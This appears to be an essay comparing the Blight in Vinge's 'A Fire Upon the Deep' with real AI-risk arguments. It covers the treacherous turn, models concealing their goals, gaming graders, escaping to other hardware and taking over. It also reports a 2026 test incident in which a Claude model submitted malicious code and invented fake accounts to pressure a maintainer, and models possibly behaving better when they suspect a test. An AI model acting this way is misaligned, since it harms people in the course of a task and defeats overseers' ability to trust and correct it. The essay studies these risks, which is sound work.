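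Introductions to AI safety mention the novel more often than its villain. AISafety.info's *Books about AI safety* says the novel greatly influenced the field's pioneers, perhaps most by showing superintelligences that humans have no hope of outwitting. It also says that the novel and Vinge's essays together persuaded some readers to start working on AI safety, which led to the birth of the field. This gives the novel too much credit. The article doesn't name these readers, and Yudkowsky, the best-documented founder, got the idea from an earlier Vinge book and still hoped for benevolent Powers seven years after *A Fire Upon the Deep* came out.

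AISafety.info's *How do fictional stories illustrate AI misalignment* discusses King Midas, the Sorcerer's Apprentice, *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and Isaac Asimov's robots, but not the Blight. A 2024 review of Vinge's first two Zones novels, written for effective altruists, takes its examples of alignment problems from the Focused slaves in the prequel. Educating Silicon's *My AI reading list* (2025) says that Vinge tends to keep the Singularity in the distance, and names the opening of *A Fire Upon the Deep* as a possible exception. It describes the scene as "the birth of a malevolent superintelligence" but doesn't discuss it further.

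One other story may borrow the Blight from Vinge, but the evidence is mixed. In this short story, written for AI safety readers, two astronauts travel to a distant planet to look for help against something called the Blight, which is dimming the stars across a region thirty light-years wide that grows at a third of the speed of light. Similar figures appear in Vinge's novel, where the enemy fleet ends up stranded thirty light-years away and the best Slow Zone ships reach almost a third of light speed. But the story's author credits Paul Christiano's essay "What failure looks like" and a phrase of Nick Bostrom's, not Vinge. This Blight also consumes planets and starlight, while Vinge's mainly takes over minds and machines. "Blight" is an ordinary English word for a spreading disease, so the two writers could easily have chosen it separately.

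### Where the picture fits

The Blight stays hidden until it is strong enough to win. Bostrom described the same pattern in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and called it the treacherous turn. An AI that wants something its makers don't, and understands that they can still retrain it or switch it off, has a good reason to behave well for now. The makers then learn very little from its good behaviour in tests, because a friendly AI and a patient unfriendly one would act alike.

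The Blight only partly matches Bostrom's case, in which the makers know they have an AI and watch how it behaves. Most of the High Lab's staff don't know there is anything to watch, because the Blight hides its existence and so has no need to pretend to be kind. Ravna's account of the months before is a closer parallel. The staff's new programs seemed to behave well then, which gave them a reason to build better ones.

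Vinge's account of the archive is where he is most convincing about how people lose control. "The archive was a friendly place," the narrator says in a passage quoted by matt.sh, because each level came with the keys to the next. The staff gained something from every step and gradually came to rely on the machines they were supposed to be checking. Developers who use AI to write their code, and then more AI to check it, could get into a similar position without anyone deciding to trust the result. The novel doesn't prove that this will end badly, but it does explain how cautious people might fail to notice that their checks had stopped being independent.

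The Blight spreads more like an escaped AI than it first seems to. An AI model is a very large file of numbers, and any computer with enough memory and speed can run a copy, but most computers don't have enough. The Blight has the same limitation. Its full mind can run only in the Transcend, and the agents it sends aboard the frigate are "not even human equivalent on this primitive hardware", in the passage Regehr quotes. An escaped AI that reached an ordinary laptop would likewise have to leave most of itself behind, or use the laptop to control something running elsewhere.

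The Blight stops resembling an unaligned AI once it starts operating people. A message in the novel raises the possibility that the Blight's territory contains no self-aware minds, only "billions of teleoperated devices". No AI can steer a person's body this way. An unaligned AI would have to persuade, pay, threaten or deceive people, who could refuse or change their minds. This gives defenders opportunities that nobody on Straum had.

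The Blight's motives are harder to judge because Vinge never says what it wants its power for. But much of its violence has a practical purpose. It steals archives and kills Powers while it hunts for Countermeasure, the one thing that has killed it before, and it abandons the search within an hour of learning where to look. An AI that only wanted to survive might do the same. People who study AI risk expect an AI with almost any ambitious goal to seek resources and resist being switched off, because both would help it reach that goal. AISafety.info makes the same point about films, where taking over the world is usually a means to something else.

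Some readers think the Blight is worse than this. In an online discussion comparing the novel with *Accelerando*, one commenter argued that the Blight values doing horrifying things to lesser minds and will accept a steep loss of efficiency to do them. The evidence is mixed. The Blight finds the High Lab's staff amusing, and it leaves Greenstalk conscious while it controls her. But the skrode may leave its Rider awake only because its designer had no reason to switch the Rider off. It is hard to find a scene where the Blight gives anything up just to make someone suffer.

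### Where it doesn't

SF Encyclopedia describes the Blight as an AI Power "reawakened from five billion years' sleep", so its goals were fixed long before humans existed. The High Lab's staff did not train it, and they have almost no influence on it beyond deciding whether to run it. Developers of current models can at least keep adjusting what they have made. The novel has no counterpart to alignment research because the Blight's goals are already fixed when the staff find it.

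Developers can also go wrong during training in a way the Straumers couldn't, by starting with clean materials and good intentions and still rewarding the wrong behaviour. Vinge puts the evil in the archive from the start, so he never has to explain how a mind acquires such goals. Anyone who took the prologue literally would look for danger in suspicious code from outside, and might overlook a problem the team was creating itself. The scene is much closer to the case of someone downloading a model that a stranger has secretly tampered with. That person can't easily see what the stranger changed, and may connect the model to all their other systems before finding out.

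The Blight is also hostile from birth, though it needs three days to become strong. In the usual argument about AI, a system can be dangerous without being hostile. Tom Chivers made this point in the title of his 2019 introduction to the subject, *The AI Does Not Hate You*. An AI that wanted to build as many computers as possible could destroy a city for its land without having any feelings about the people living there. An AI might also be helpful almost all the time and dangerous only in unusual situations, unlike the Blight, which has a single, settled purpose.

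The Blight is also an exception among the novel's superintelligences. The commenter who accused it of cruelty also pointed out that the researchers dig up something unusually nasty by the standards of their universe, where most Powers leave lesser beings alone. In the argument for worrying about AI, harm is the normal outcome, because a superintelligence with almost any goal could use the Earth's matter and energy. A harmless outcome would need explaining. The Zones explain it in the novel, but nothing protects us in the same way.

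Old One may be a more useful warning than the Blight, because it nearly ruined the company that ran Relay and deceived Pham about his whole life without meaning anyone there any harm.

The ending is the part of the novel that applies least to real AI. The 2026 reader says that superintelligences who cared about the people of the Beyond helped to stop the Blight, and that we have little reason to expect such luck. The warning is sound, but it credits the rescuers with more care than the novel shows. Old One helped only once the Blight was killing it, and nobody finds out why the makers of Countermeasure built it. The survivors were lucky that something far more powerful than they were had the same enemy. To copy this solution, people on Earth would have to rely on one superintelligence to defeat another, with little say in what it did along the way.

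### Two pieces of evidence from 2026

Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, spoke at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Forbes Australia reported that he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years (*'Sock puppets'*, November 2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for actually helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. The takeover he fears would somewhat resemble the Blight's, but it would begin in training rather than with an ancient evil and a stolen recipe. A model that had learned to care about its score would have a reason to mislead whoever did the scoring. It could learn concealment, the Blight's most realistic habit, simply because its developers kept rewarding results they couldn't check. This is one well-informed person's forecast, so it can't settle whether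 a takeover will happen, but the source of danger he describes is missing from the novel.

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) examines the second case, a cybersecurity test in July in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. The model submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The test had left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, and the institute says no harm resulted. When researchers replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person didn't make it attack less often, though when asked separately, it often said such an attack would be harmful. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, October 2026) calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

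The fake accounts recall Ravna's theory about the High Lab, where she thought false reports had made the cautious people look foolish. Here a model did invent people to wear down somebody whose job was to say no. But nothing in these findings suggests a hidden, lasting purpose like the Blight's. The model's fault seems more ordinary, in that it could recognise harm when asked about it and still cause that harm during a task. This might make little difference to the maintainer, but it matters a good deal to developers, because they can't find out what a model will do just by asking what it thinks is right.

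The institute also found that newer Claude models attacked less often and were more likely to say they were being tested. The lower attack rate is encouraging, but some of it may come from models behaving better when they suspect a test. That behavior would resemble the Blight's patience, although the Blight would not have mentioned its suspicions.

### Does such fiction help?

People who want more stories about AI usually argue that a general warning is hard to take seriously until someone makes it concrete. *AI Fables* made this case and asked readers to write or suggest stories that could give people an intuitive grasp of the ideas behind AI risk. The story about the two astronauts was meant to give the public something better than another comparison with *The Terminator*. One reader has had mixed success using it to explain AI risk to left-leaning friends who dislike the idea that AI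 could be powerful at all. A novelist who writes about AI reports that several people now working on AI safety say one of the novelist's books alerted them to the danger.

The Blight can be useful in the same way. Someone who has never wondered whether a computer might lie about its own test results can pick up the idea from a few pages of the prologue. The prologue also doesn't depend on the assumption, common in older stories and now dated, that a machine will act like a genie and do exactly what it was told instead of what the person meant. A commenter on *AI Fables* had written about such genies before deep learning took over, but advised against them now that it had. Language models are fairly good at working out what people mean, though AISafety.info says it is still in dispute whether this makes the genie's kind of failure less likely. The dispute doesn't affect the novel, because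 nobody gives the Blight a wish to misunderstand.

The most common complaint about fictional AIs is that people see them as malicious instead of merely amoral, and it fully applies to the Blight. AISafety.info reports that many people in the field dislike *The Terminator* as an example because the public sees its AI, Skynet, this way. Defenders of the films reply that Skynet attacks people because they threaten its goals, that it fights back when they try to disable it, and that an arms race made it hard to avoid. The first two defences also apply to the Blight, but the third doesn't because Vinge dropped the war that drove the researchers in his early draft. That change made the researchers less like today's AI companies.

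A commenter on *That Alien Message The Animation*, a film of one of Yudkowsky's stories, objected that the story seemed to present as fact an AI that arrives without any warning incidents, improves extremely fast, is nearly all-powerful compared with us and is automatically malevolent. Only the objection about malevolence fully applies to *A Fire Upon the Deep*. The people of the Beyond have had tens of thousands of warnings, by Ravna's count. The Blight's last leap takes seconds, but the staff spend about a year building the machines it needs. It is immensely powerful, but its enemy escapes because of a light-second's delay and a missed inventory entry.

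Novels also have biases. *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story* recommends Stross's novel for building intuitions about a world that AI is speeding up. It praises Stross for not trying to achieve a political outcome, but warns that he was trying to tell a good story that humans could follow. Vinge had the same bias, since his plot needed a Blight with blind spots and his readers needed one with recognisable fears. In the prologue, the Blight overlooks an escaping ship and panics when it notices, but this reflects the needs of a thriller and isn't good evidence of how a superintelligence would behave.

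Frightening stories may not reliably frighten people. One commenter suspected that many readers of Vinge and Stross took the warnings as an invitation, and recalled groups in the 2000s that awaited the Singularity almost as a messiah. Yudkowsky's early hopes for the Powers fit this suspicion, since he already knew the novel well. Fiction can apparently make an idea feel real without determining whether readers hope for it or fear it.

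AISafety.info recommends treating such stories as illustrations rather than arguments, which seems right but leaves open what makes a good illustration. AI Impacts' *Fiction relevant to AI futurism* collects works that seem plausible or "correctly evocative". It also includes drafts from a project whose writers ask readers to criticise anything unrealistic, then revise. The Blight could meet the looser standard, since the High Lab's mixture of excitement, caution and self-deception is easy to believe. It would do badly in the revision process because readers would probably first ask where its goals came from.

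Writers who start from that question tend to produce quieter villains. One example is the story about the astronauts, which is mainly about the planet they visit. Companies there let AI run more and more of the business, and each AI pursued the measures of success it had been given. In time the companies mostly traded with one another, and their factories kept growing while people could no longer buy food. Nobody hated these people, and the AIs went on writing polite emails about serving their customers. The story is much closer to Christiano's worry than Vinge's prologue is.

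Readers found it harder to believe, though. One asked who was supposed to be buying all the products, and why shareholders hadn't sold once they saw where things were going. The same reader argued that language models already understand what people mean by maximising shareholder value and wouldn't take it to such an extreme. The author replied that a system's using the right words about a goal is weak evidence of what it will do to the physical world, and the UK institute's findings support this. The author also admitted that gradual failure is hard to make exciting. Perhaps for this reason, the story keeps its Blight in the background as the obvious horror that brought the astronauts there. Then one of them watches an assembly line make plush toys for a population that died long ago, and tells the other she has found something just as scary.
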